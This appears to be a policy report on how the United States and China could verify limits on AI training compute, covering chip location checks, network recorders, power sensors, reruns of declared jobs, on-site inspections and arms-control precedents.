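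| | Limit on training compute | Notice of large runs |
|---|---|---|
| What compliance costs a developer | The larger model | Secrecy about its plans |
| Declaration of chips | Essential | Useful for spotting who could carry out a large run |
| Accounting for use | Nearly all large-scale use | Spot checks at the largest clusters may be enough |
| Finding a violation after the run | Usually too late | Still useful, since the other side can demand the missing details |
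| Likely ways to cheat | Hide chips, split runs or relabel them | Understate a run or fail to report it |

In the deterrence example from the first section, the chance of detection had to exceed 67% to deter cheating that brought a large gain, but only 17% if the gain was small, as it might be if the developer gained only secrecy. The hidden 16-bit cluster in the earlier example had a 39% chance of discovery, which would deter a developer from hiding a run it could legally carry out in the open, but not one that wanted a forbidden model. These figures are invented, and a military programme might value secrecy far more.

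The two measures can also work together. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three of the four proposals with a cap on training start licensing or monitoring at a hundredth of the cap. Developers would then have to declare a run long before it approached the cap, so a developer who cheated would have to hide almost all of the run instead of only the last part.

Without inspectors, each government could at least compare the other's notices with the models that appear. A powerful new model with no matching notice would justify asking the other government about it. This would work best for runs far above the threshold. For a model like Claude Opus 4, whose estimated range of training compute includes 10^26, the developer could reply that it had stayed just below the threshold, and outsiders would have no good way to disprove this.

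## Could chips and attached devices do the checking?

Hardware-based verification could help determine whether a developer had stayed below a compute threshold. It would collect evidence inside the data centre, using features built into the chips or devices attached to them. Researchers tested several of the components in 2026, but nobody has yet built a system that could withstand a determined government.

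### Location from signal delay

A chip's location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies over fibre within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km away. Suppose an exporter sold the chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore, but smugglers moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the server. The reply would then take at least 26 milliseconds.

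The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply rules out distant places, but a slow one doesn't show where the chip is. Each millisecond the chip spends on signing adds 100 km of uncertainty. The method is still precise enough to show that a chip is in the wrong part of the world. To show that the chip is in its declared data centre and not in a warehouse 50 km away, the server would need to be nearby and measure delays to within half a millisecond.

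*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as highly effective and estimates that exporters or the US government could introduce it in about a year, because recent chips can already sign messages. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in storage. According to Scher and Thiergart, its main weakness is that an operator could extract a chip's private key, load it into a cheap device near the server, and send the chip anywhere.

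### Reports signed by the chip

A chip could also report what it is doing. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work:

1. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it run only approved system software.
2. The operator declares each job, including whether it is training or inference and where in memory the model and data are.
3. The system software compares the declaration with what the chip does and signs a certificate describing the job.
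4. The chip keeps a count of its certificates that the operator can't reset, so a missing certificate leaves a gap.

Some of this technology already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with "confidential computing", which lets an approved program process encrypted data without revealing the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. Developers have released a limited version of the certificates as open-source software.

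Chips are hard to secure against their operator, who owns them and has plenty of time to attack them. A graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. They expect that, without a major effort, a state will be able to get around the security features of AI chips. Even a secure chip might not reliably recognise a model that its operator had disguised as ordinary data.

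### Limits and recorders on the network

Limiting the connections between groups of chips avoids most of these problems, because the chips don't have to report anything. Suppose a group of 128 chips has an outside link of 100 million bits a second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, sending the text alone uses about 8% of the link's capacity. To take part in a larger training run, the group would have to exchange updates to the whole model with other groups. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange would take more than four hours, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

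Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. However, inspectors would have to check that there were no other cables. A training method that reduced the traffic a hundredfold, as Google DeepMind's Streaming DiLoCo did for smaller models, would cut each exchange in the example to under three minutes.

Recorders provide more information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes recorders that sit on every link between a data centre and the outside world. They calculate a fingerprint of everything that passes and send only the fingerprints to the other country, while the operator stores the original data. Later, the other country picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, which checks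 the data and reruns the work that produced them. The operator could still train a model secretly inside the building, but would find it hard to get the finished model out.

The device also has to prevent hidden messages. An operator could encode information in unused parts of a data packet or in the gaps between packets, so the device would overwrite the unused parts and release packets on a fixed schedule. Nobody has built it yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration.

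Baker and colleagues would place recorders between the servers to observe more of a training run. Traffic there could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so each recorder could keep only a random sample. Recording the traffic of individual chips would be harder, because manufacturers package the chips and their memory together and keep the connections proprietary.

### Sensors on the power cable

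Another approach is to measure the electric current a chip draws. Kimpson clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector only on permitted work (inference and idling) so that it flagged anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

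The result is impressive, but it comes from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, far smaller than any frontier model. The operator in the experiment also didn't adjust its tricks to fool the detector. Kimpson summarises two other 2026 studies, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, in which detectors were 97–98% accurate at recognising training. Detection fell below 50% against some disguises, but a second test in Gargiulo and Kulp's study brought it back to at least 98%.

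The most worrying failure happened during setup. The verifier has to record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips, and an operator could secretly train a model during that recording. In one of Kimpson's experiments, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute calibration recording stopped the detector from detecting one form of hidden training. The detector raised no alarms on declared work and still identified openly declared training, so testing it with a known example would not have revealed the problem.

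### Rerunning part of a declared job

Recorders and sensors produce evidence, but someone still has to compare it with the operator's account. For example, if a developer declares a 100-day training run on 10,000 chips, someone has to check whether the evidence matches that declaration.

1. Every hour, the operator saves the current state of the model and sends the other country its fingerprint. This divides the run into 2,400 segments, which the operator can no longer change unnoticed.
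2. When the run is over, the other country picks 50 segments at random.
3. The operator takes the code, the training data and the saved states for those segments to a secure computing cluster.
4. The cluster repeats each hour of work and compares its result with the saved state.

If 5% of the segments are false, a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 40%, and raising it to 95% would take about 280 segments. Rerunning the 50 segments uses 500,000 chip-hours, which would take a cluster of 1,000 chips about three weeks. By then, the developer could have copied the finished model, so sampling during the training run would be better.

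Records of inference take much less work to check because each one is small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there were.

A match shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but it doesn't prove that the operator did that work. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that copies finished weights from a file disguised as data, and records that combine pieces of different runs. To make such fakes harder, the rules could require the developer to start from random weights and use the data in a random order, both of which the other side could verify. These requirements don't work well for forms of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, and developers increasingly rely on those forms.

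Rerunning a declared job also can't reveal a second job that the operator never declared. Finding one requires a recorder, a sensor or an account of how the operator used all the chips' time.

### When an honest rerun doesn't match

Even an honest operator may fail the comparison. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

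In a data centre, the order in which a chip adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is handling, according to *DiFR* (2025). Different chips and software also add in different orders. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. In training, each step starts from the result of the last one, so the differences can build up.

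If a check accepts results that are close enough, a cheat can exploit the tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information in each output token and still pass. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 million bits a second. In the worst case, the operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days while every answer looked normal.

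Exact reruns would close this gap, and progress towards them has been quick. *Vosti* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and the makers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have added modes for repeatable output to their production software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs down to the last bit without those modes by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software, given a detailed enough record of the run. The rounding errors then become useful evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer.

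But imitating a chip can be about 10,000 times slower than using the real one, according to an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues, which would limit the method to tiny samples. Cankaya tested only Nvidia chips, and an American verifier checking a data centre full of Huawei chips would need either some of the same chips or a faithful imitation of them. DiFR predicts that statistical comparison will remain necessary wherever operators use a mixture of chips and software.

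### Two complete designs

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network recorders, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals, backed by reruns. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, should be able to verify an agreement by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

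Each technical layer also needs a way to deal with hidden data centres, where nobody would have attached a recorder. One option is to track every chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. Another is to build chips, or sealed servers, that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a digital licence. Licences would make hidden chips useless, but whoever issues them could also switch off a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a country issues its own licences from a few known chips, and the other side watches those chips but has no veto.

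If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 94% chance. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", but network recorders and power sensors would probably both rely on the same secure cluster to analyse their data. Compromising that cluster could defeat both at once.

The Oxford scheme of Harack and colleagues has fewer parts. It would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a separate data centre, with equipment and code that both countries have checked, where they can run private computations. Roughly, the devices would record evidence about what the chips did, and the separate centre would test that evidence without showing either side the other's models or data. Harack and colleagues designed the scheme for difficult conditions in which developers can train large models across many small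 sites, training methods improve quickly, and the agreement covers even the AI used by militaries and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues' design for a secure cluster suggests how two rivals might share such a building. The inspecting country supplies and guards the computers in an inner room. The country under inspection controls the outer room, where it can block radio signals and wires and search people as they leave. This lets the inspecting country trust the calculation, while the country under inspection can see how much information comes out.

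| Part | Design | State of development | Time estimates and 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Six layers | Exist in commercial chips, but probably not secure against a state | About a year for delay-based location checks (*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*) |
| Network recorders | Six layers | Proposed in detail but not built | A few months for a demonstration (Cankaya and colleagues) |
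| Power sensors and reruns | Six layers | Prototypes of both | Kimpson's sensor test and Cankaya's exact reruns, both 2026 |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Six layers | In use for other purposes | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Narrow-purpose devices | Oxford | Proposed | A few years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Mutually verified data centre | Oxford | Proposed | The same |

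Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of attached device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Their estimate counts from when the work starts, and few people were paying for that work. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024 and expected another $2–10 million for the wider field in 2025. The Oxford estimate of a "few years" likewise counts from when governments begin a serious effort.

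The Oxford scheme seems the more realistic first target for the United States and China, because it doesn't require either country to trust the other's AI chips. But it depends heavily on one building. Adding the three layers that rely on people would help and would require no new technology.

### Who makes the device?

An American device in a Chinese data centre could be used to spy, and a Chinese one could be built to miss violations. Each side would therefore want a say in how the devices are designed, made and installed.

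Baker and colleagues recommend that both countries use one simple, openly published design, perhaps developed jointly. Each side could watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take some of them apart. Suppose one country delivers 10,000 devices, 100 of them secretly altered. Taking apart 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one altered device. But a spy may need only one altered device, and a random sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it.

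Random checks therefore protect better against widespread sabotage than against spying. Limiting what a device can send is a safer way to prevent spying. In the recorder designed by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive splitter divides the light in the fibre that carries the fingerprints, so the operator receives an exact copy of everything the other country gets. Both countries contribute to any random numbers the recorder needs, so neither can use them to hide a message. The device doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

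Modern chips are extremely hard to check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 Oxford study by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. An attacker might alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap a component during packaging, and no later update could fix the tampering. Simple recorders made of older, slower parts would have a big advantage because they would give an attacker fewer places to hide something.

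### The dispute over backdoors

The two countries have already had a similar argument over verifying where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and House members from both parties introduced a companion bill. As introduced, Cotton's bill would require makers of export-controlled AI chips to add a way to verify the chips' location, and they would have to do so within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

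In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' demands for tracking and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches, but it couldn't easily prove this, because showing that a chip has no hidden function requires examining the whole chip.

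A location check that both governments had agreed to and examined would be technically similar to the one in the bill. Beijing was presumably worried that a rival might impose and control the feature. If American chips carry tracking features that China never accepted, Chinese officials will probably be more suspicious when American negotiators propose verification devices. But if exporters use location checks for several years, both sides will learn how well they work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* makes this second argument but doesn't address the suspicion.

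China is also becoming less dependent on American chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips. As China uses more Huawei chips, security features built into Nvidia's chips become less useful for checking an agreement. To check Huawei chips the same way, the United States would have to rely on features designed in China, which it would trust no more than China trusts Nvidia's. Attached devices avoid this problem because they can work with chips from any maker, although engineers would have to calibrate power sensors separately for each type of chip.

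A chip's location also doesn't reliably show who is using it. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a delay check would correctly show that they had never left Malaysia. In November 2026, the United States set limits on this kind of remote access. To enforce such limits, cloud companies have to identify their customers, which no chip feature can do for them.

### What still needs a visit

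Once devices are working, they could replace a lot of inspection because they run day and night. But each device depends on physical facts that it can't verify.

Installation is the most important moment. Someone has to confirm that every cable passes through a recorder and that the building has no hidden room with its own connection. For power sensors, someone must also ensure that the operator runs only permitted work while the verifier records the reference. As Kimpson's experiment showed, a mistake at this stage may never appear in the data.

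The checks would have to continue because staff keep opening the equipment for repairs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips. Some repairs would involve breaking a seal or unplugging a cable, giving staff a good opportunity to bypass a device. Tamper-evident cameras could record the repairs, and inspectors could visit occasionally to examine the cameras and a random sample of seals. How much the inspectors could see would depend on politics as well as technology.

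Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with genuine-looking labels to hide that the real ones were missing, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Asking each chip for a signed reply would have exposed the dummies, unless the smugglers had also extracted the chips' signing keys. Inspectors could discover that someone had moved a key to a fake device, so each kind of check can catch cheating that the other misses.

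As a fallback, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require owners to switch off certain chips if its technical body decides that nobody can adequately verify what the chips are doing. Inspectors or another approved method would then keep confirming that the chips stay off, which is much easier than checking what they are computing.

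## What would inspectors need to see, and would either government let them?

Even with monitoring devices in data centres, inspectors would have to check that operators installed them properly and look for buildings that have none. Much of this work would be ordinary, such as reading serial numbers, tracing cables and asking questions. Governments worry about what else inspectors might learn while on site.

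### A visit to a data centre

Suppose an American team visits a data centre where China has declared 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server. If two inspectors need five minutes to open a server and read its chips' serial numbers, five pairs would take 26 eight-hour days to check all 12,500 servers. Checking 300 chosen at random would take about five hours. If 1% of the servers didn't match China's declaration, the team would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Wasil and colleagues would also have the team check that the chips are approved types and show no signs of tampering.

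The team would then check seals and cabling. The IAEA puts numbered seals on containers of nuclear material, and its inspectors look for signs that anyone has opened or replaced them. Seals on server cabinets could work the same way. The team would also trace the network cables out of the building to see whether any bypass a recorder.

To find an undeclared room, inspectors could compare the building's outside measurements with its floor plans and follow the pipes and power lines. Another 10,000 H100s would draw about 15 MW, a tenth of what the declared chips and their servers draw, so the extra load should show up on the electricity meters.

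Logs are most useful when inspectors can compare them with records that other people keep for other reasons. An operator can doctor a job log, but would also have to doctor the repair tickets and power records to match. If the log shows that the chips were idle in March, but technicians were replacing network parts every few hours that month, the operator has to explain the discrepancy. Two engineers interviewed separately may also contradict each other about the same job. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to arrange but of unclear value, because a violator's staff may lie well.

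Inspectors might also visit chip factories and AI developers. A factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, limit how many chips it can make. At a developer, inspectors could review code, check how staff ran safety evaluations and ask about security concerns. According to Wasil and colleagues, a developer could evade inspection by moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer.

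| Task | What it can establish | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers | Whether the chips match the declaration | Suppliers, including any that broke export controls |
| Checking seals and cabling | Whether anyone has moved chips or bypassed a recorder | The network design, which may be a trade secret |
| Searching for undeclared rooms | Whether the building holds more computers than declared | Military work, and weak points in the power and cooling |
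| Reading logs | What the chips were doing | Customer data and training methods |
| Reviewing code and evaluations | Whether a developer follows agreed rules | Trade secrets and, if inspectors can use the developer's systems, model weights |
| Interviewing staff | Contradictions, and violations that left no other trace | Anything the employee knows |
| Visiting a suspect site at short notice | Whether a hidden data centre exists | Unrelated military or commercial secrets, if the suspicion is wrong |

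Model weights are the easiest of these secrets to protect during a data-centre visit, because inspectors can count chips, trace cables and search rooms without logging in to anything.

### Chips stay put, but a training run can stop

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member country, and the host must give inspectors access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. To remove 10,000 chips in that time, an operator would have to take out a server every five minutes. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must also start recording the vehicles that leave the site. But an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete its files in minutes. A challenge inspection could therefore find hidden chips, but inspectors would need records or devices to learn what the chips had been used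 for.

Annual quotas have a similar limitation. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If a country declared 200 AI data centres and its rival visited 18 at random each year, inspectors would have about a 2.5% chance of visiting any particular site during a 100-day training run. A low rate matters less for missiles, because an undeclared missile that inspectors miss this year will probably still exist next year.

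Permanent monitoring avoids the problem of timing. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out, while a Soviet team did the same in Magna, Utah. Scher and Thiergart suggest a version for data centres, in which both sides would monitor the entrances and inspectors would train their own cameras on the chips. They estimate it would take less than two years to develop. The monitoring would show whether anyone had added or removed chips, but not what the chips were computing.

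### What governments have accepted before

| Agreement | Access | Record |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 20 short-notice inspections a year for each side, later 15 and then 10, plus the resident teams | Inspections ran from 1988 to 2001, as agreed |
| New START, 2010 | 18 inspections a year for each side | 328 in total, none after March 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Routine inspections of chemical plants, about 240 worldwide in a normal year, and challenge inspections | Thousands of routine inspections, but no known challenge inspection |
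| Voluntary agreements with the IAEA (United States 1980, China 1989) | Civil nuclear sites on a list that each government draws up | The IAEA inspects only a few of the listed sites |

New START inspectors counted the warheads on deployed missiles and confirmed that each side had converted or destroyed weapons as it claimed. They carried out 328 inspections in nine years, about 36 a year, so both sides used nearly their whole quota. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never restarted. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in 2021, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026 after nearly six of its fifteen years without inspections,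 so even a well-practised system may fail when relations between the parties collapse.

No challenge inspection has taken place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it is unclear why. The threat of one may have deterred violations, but governments may also be reluctant to request one, because an accuser risks finding nothing, revealing what its spies know and facing a challenge in return. An AI agreement might work better if it gave each side a small quota of short-notice visits and expected both to use it, so that a visit would not be seen as an accusation.

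Both the United States and China belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and host its routine inspections. As recognised nuclear-weapon states, they had no duty to accept IAEA inspections, but both volunteered some civil sites, excluding those connected with national security. These precedents show that both governments can accept foreign inspectors in sensitive industries, although neither has opened its most secret work to them.

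### Why a government with nothing to hide may refuse

A government could prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it, but inspectors also learn things that would help their side in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is why rivals often fail to avoid an expensive arms race. Inspections under an agreement therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating (transparency), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned (security).

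The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Deterring a violation requires a detection probability above 0.67, as in the first section's example. Keeping the agreement is worth 5 to the inspecting government, so whatever else its inspectors learn must be worth less than 5.

| Access | Detection probability | Value of other secrets at a commercial site | The same at a site that also does military work |
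|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting chips | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting chips, tracing cables and reading logs | 0.75 | 4 | 8 |
| Unrestricted access | 0.95 | 12 | 24 |

At the commercial site, inspectors can meet both requirements by counting chips and reading logs. At the site with military work, no level of access meets both. Counting chips there is safe, but inspectors would have to read logs to detect enough, and the logs would reveal too much.

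Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Their model may be optimistic for AI. It assumes that a successful violation becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in negotiations. A government might instead use a forbidden AI model quietly, for research or espionage. Suppose a violator has a 30% chance of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a 50% chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. If success becomes public at once, the violation comes to light 65% of the time. If a completed violation stays secret unless monitors catch it, and they have the same 50% chance of doing so, that falls to 50%.

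Iraq shows how damaging this conflict can be. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

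An AI agreement would also have to settle how to interpret a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses, and that a treaty can make refusal itself a breach. It seems safer to treat refusal as a procedural breach with its own penalty than as proof that a forbidden model exists.

A government may also refuse inspections to hide its weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers limited large warships between the wars, because spies and newspapers could count them. They failed to limit air forces, partly because factories could easily switch from civilian to military aircraft.

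The historical evidence supports the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. How dangerous an inspection would be is also partly a matter of judgement. In the first round of INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them at its own sensitive plants. In the second round, it proposed access to only one production site. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The two governments reached a deal after American negotiators redesigned the inspections and Soviet politicians stopped deferring to their generals.

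### What a data centre would give away

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, the effect on cooperation depends on how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart and how closely they are integrated. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look reveals more when the uses share facilities.

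AI is hard to inspect on both counts. The same chip can do work for a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day, and a commercial data centre may hold data from thousands of customers who never agreed to an inspection.

The data center building is sensitive too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a deterrence strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance in AI. A government that expected such sabotage would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see its electrical transformers and cooling pumps.

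Each country would also have its own secrets to protect. American developers would worry most about their models and training methods, because China could use them to catch up. China might worry that a count would reveal how few advanced chips it has, much as Britain worried about its stocks. An inspection might also reveal smuggled chips. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Chinese officials would probably expect any chip serial numbers that inspectors recorded to reach smuggling investigators.

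One option is to exempt military data centres, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of civil reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. But a violator could then train a forbidden model inside an exempt building. Inspectors could limit this without going in, by counting the chips that pass through the gate. A site with at most 5,000 H100s, for example, would need at least 580 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run at 40% utilisation.

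### Managed access and yes-or-no answers

Negotiators have often used managed access, which limits what inspectors see, instead of abandoning inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers during a challenge inspection. The host can also limit sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads while inspectors counted them.

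In a data centre, the host could cover screens and customers' labels. The inspectors could leave their electronics outside, choose cabinets at random, and take away only a form both sides had read. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors might get enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run without learning exactly what the chips were doing.

Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, are probably the closest precedent, because a leaked design would be commercially valuable and dangerous. In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge hall within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year. Short notice made it hard to hide a change in the piping that would allow the plant to make weapons-grade uranium, and inspectors didn't need to see inside the centrifuges.

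Instruments can further limit what inspectors learn. With the neutron measurements mentioned earlier, INF inspectors could tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, without learning the SS-25's technical details.

For AI, an agreed program could read the operator's logs and answer only "yes" or "no" to a question such as "Did any job use more than 5,000 chips for more than 30 days?" But the operator writes those logs and could fake them more easily than it could fake neutrons, so inspectors would have to compare them with other evidence, such as power meter readings.

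Yes-or-no answers can also leak secrets if inspectors choose the questions. An inspector who halves the range with each question can pick out one value from about a million in 20 questions, which is enough to learn the size of a developer's largest training run quite precisely. An agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has proposed similarly limiting weapons inspections to the parts of a system that AI must not control, such as the software that releases a weapon. A cryptographic fingerprint of that software would let inspectors check on a later visit that it had not changed. This could make the promise to keep humans in control of military decisions easier to check, although each military would still have to show a rival some of its weapons software.

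A neutral organisation could inspect and report only whether each side was complying. According to Coe and Vaynman, this would in principle eliminate the conflict. In practice, both governments would have to trust that the organisation would report a violation and that the other side hadn't infiltrated it. The UN inspections in Iraq are a bad precedent for that trust.

### What officials have said

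Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would admit foreign AI inspectors. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both September statements, and neither passage mentions inspection.

Trump came closest to refusing in September, when he said he didn't want to "open it up" to China. His reason, CBS News reported, was that the United States was at least a year ahead. At the November summit, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That would seem to rule out an international inspectorate while he is president, although he wasn't answering a question about inspectors.

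Some members of Congress want to go further. Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, citing The Verge, reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to ask whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency under a treaty. He didn't expect complete answers. He also proposed that a group of American and Chinese experts work out how to check compliance. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

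Chinese officials have said more about inspection in other fields, such as nuclear weapons, where they have long argued that transparency about intentions matters more than transparency about how many weapons a country has. Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has explained that uncertainty about numbers helps protect a small arsenal. The same argument could apply to a country with fewer AI chips.

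On biological weapons, however, Beijing has repeatedly called for a binding verification protocol. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, partly because it thought visits would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that may threaten national security. China may therefore not always be the more reluctant side.

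Some Chinese scientists have also supported work on verification. In 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice that called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. The signatories weren't speaking for their governments.

### What analysts infer

Much of what Americans believe about China's position on AI inspections is inference. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the paper that people in Washington wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications hides a programme to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Most insiders the paper consulted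 took that focus at face value. Neither Sullivan nor Sheehan was describing a Chinese response to an inspection proposal.

American policymakers have been reluctant too. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said there was "almost no support" among them for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said this before the two governments agreed to their dialogue, so opinion may have shifted somewhat.

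The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Independent evaluators, however, have no continuing right of access to laboratories during training. Chinese developers are therefore used to inspection by the state, but foreign inspectors would be asking for access that even independent evaluators in China don't have.

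It is reasonable to believe that neither government would allow unrestricted visits to its laboratories and military sites. It is much less certain that they would refuse a limited count of chips in commercial data centres, because nobody seems to have made either government a detailed public offer.

### What would change their answers

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that clever verification is of little use until both sides are at least open to a deal. Chinese regulators have given way under pressure on a different kind of inspection. For years, they kept American audit inspectors from examining the records of accounting firms in China. They relented in 2022, when Chinese companies faced removal from US stock exchanges, and more than 30 American staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing the firms' work.

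Beijing might similarly accept chip counts in return for easier access to advanced chips. Baker and colleagues argue that American companies could gain too, if checks on how buyers use exported chips replaced some outright bans. Washington would have to decide whether better knowledge of China's computing capacity justified increasing that capacity.

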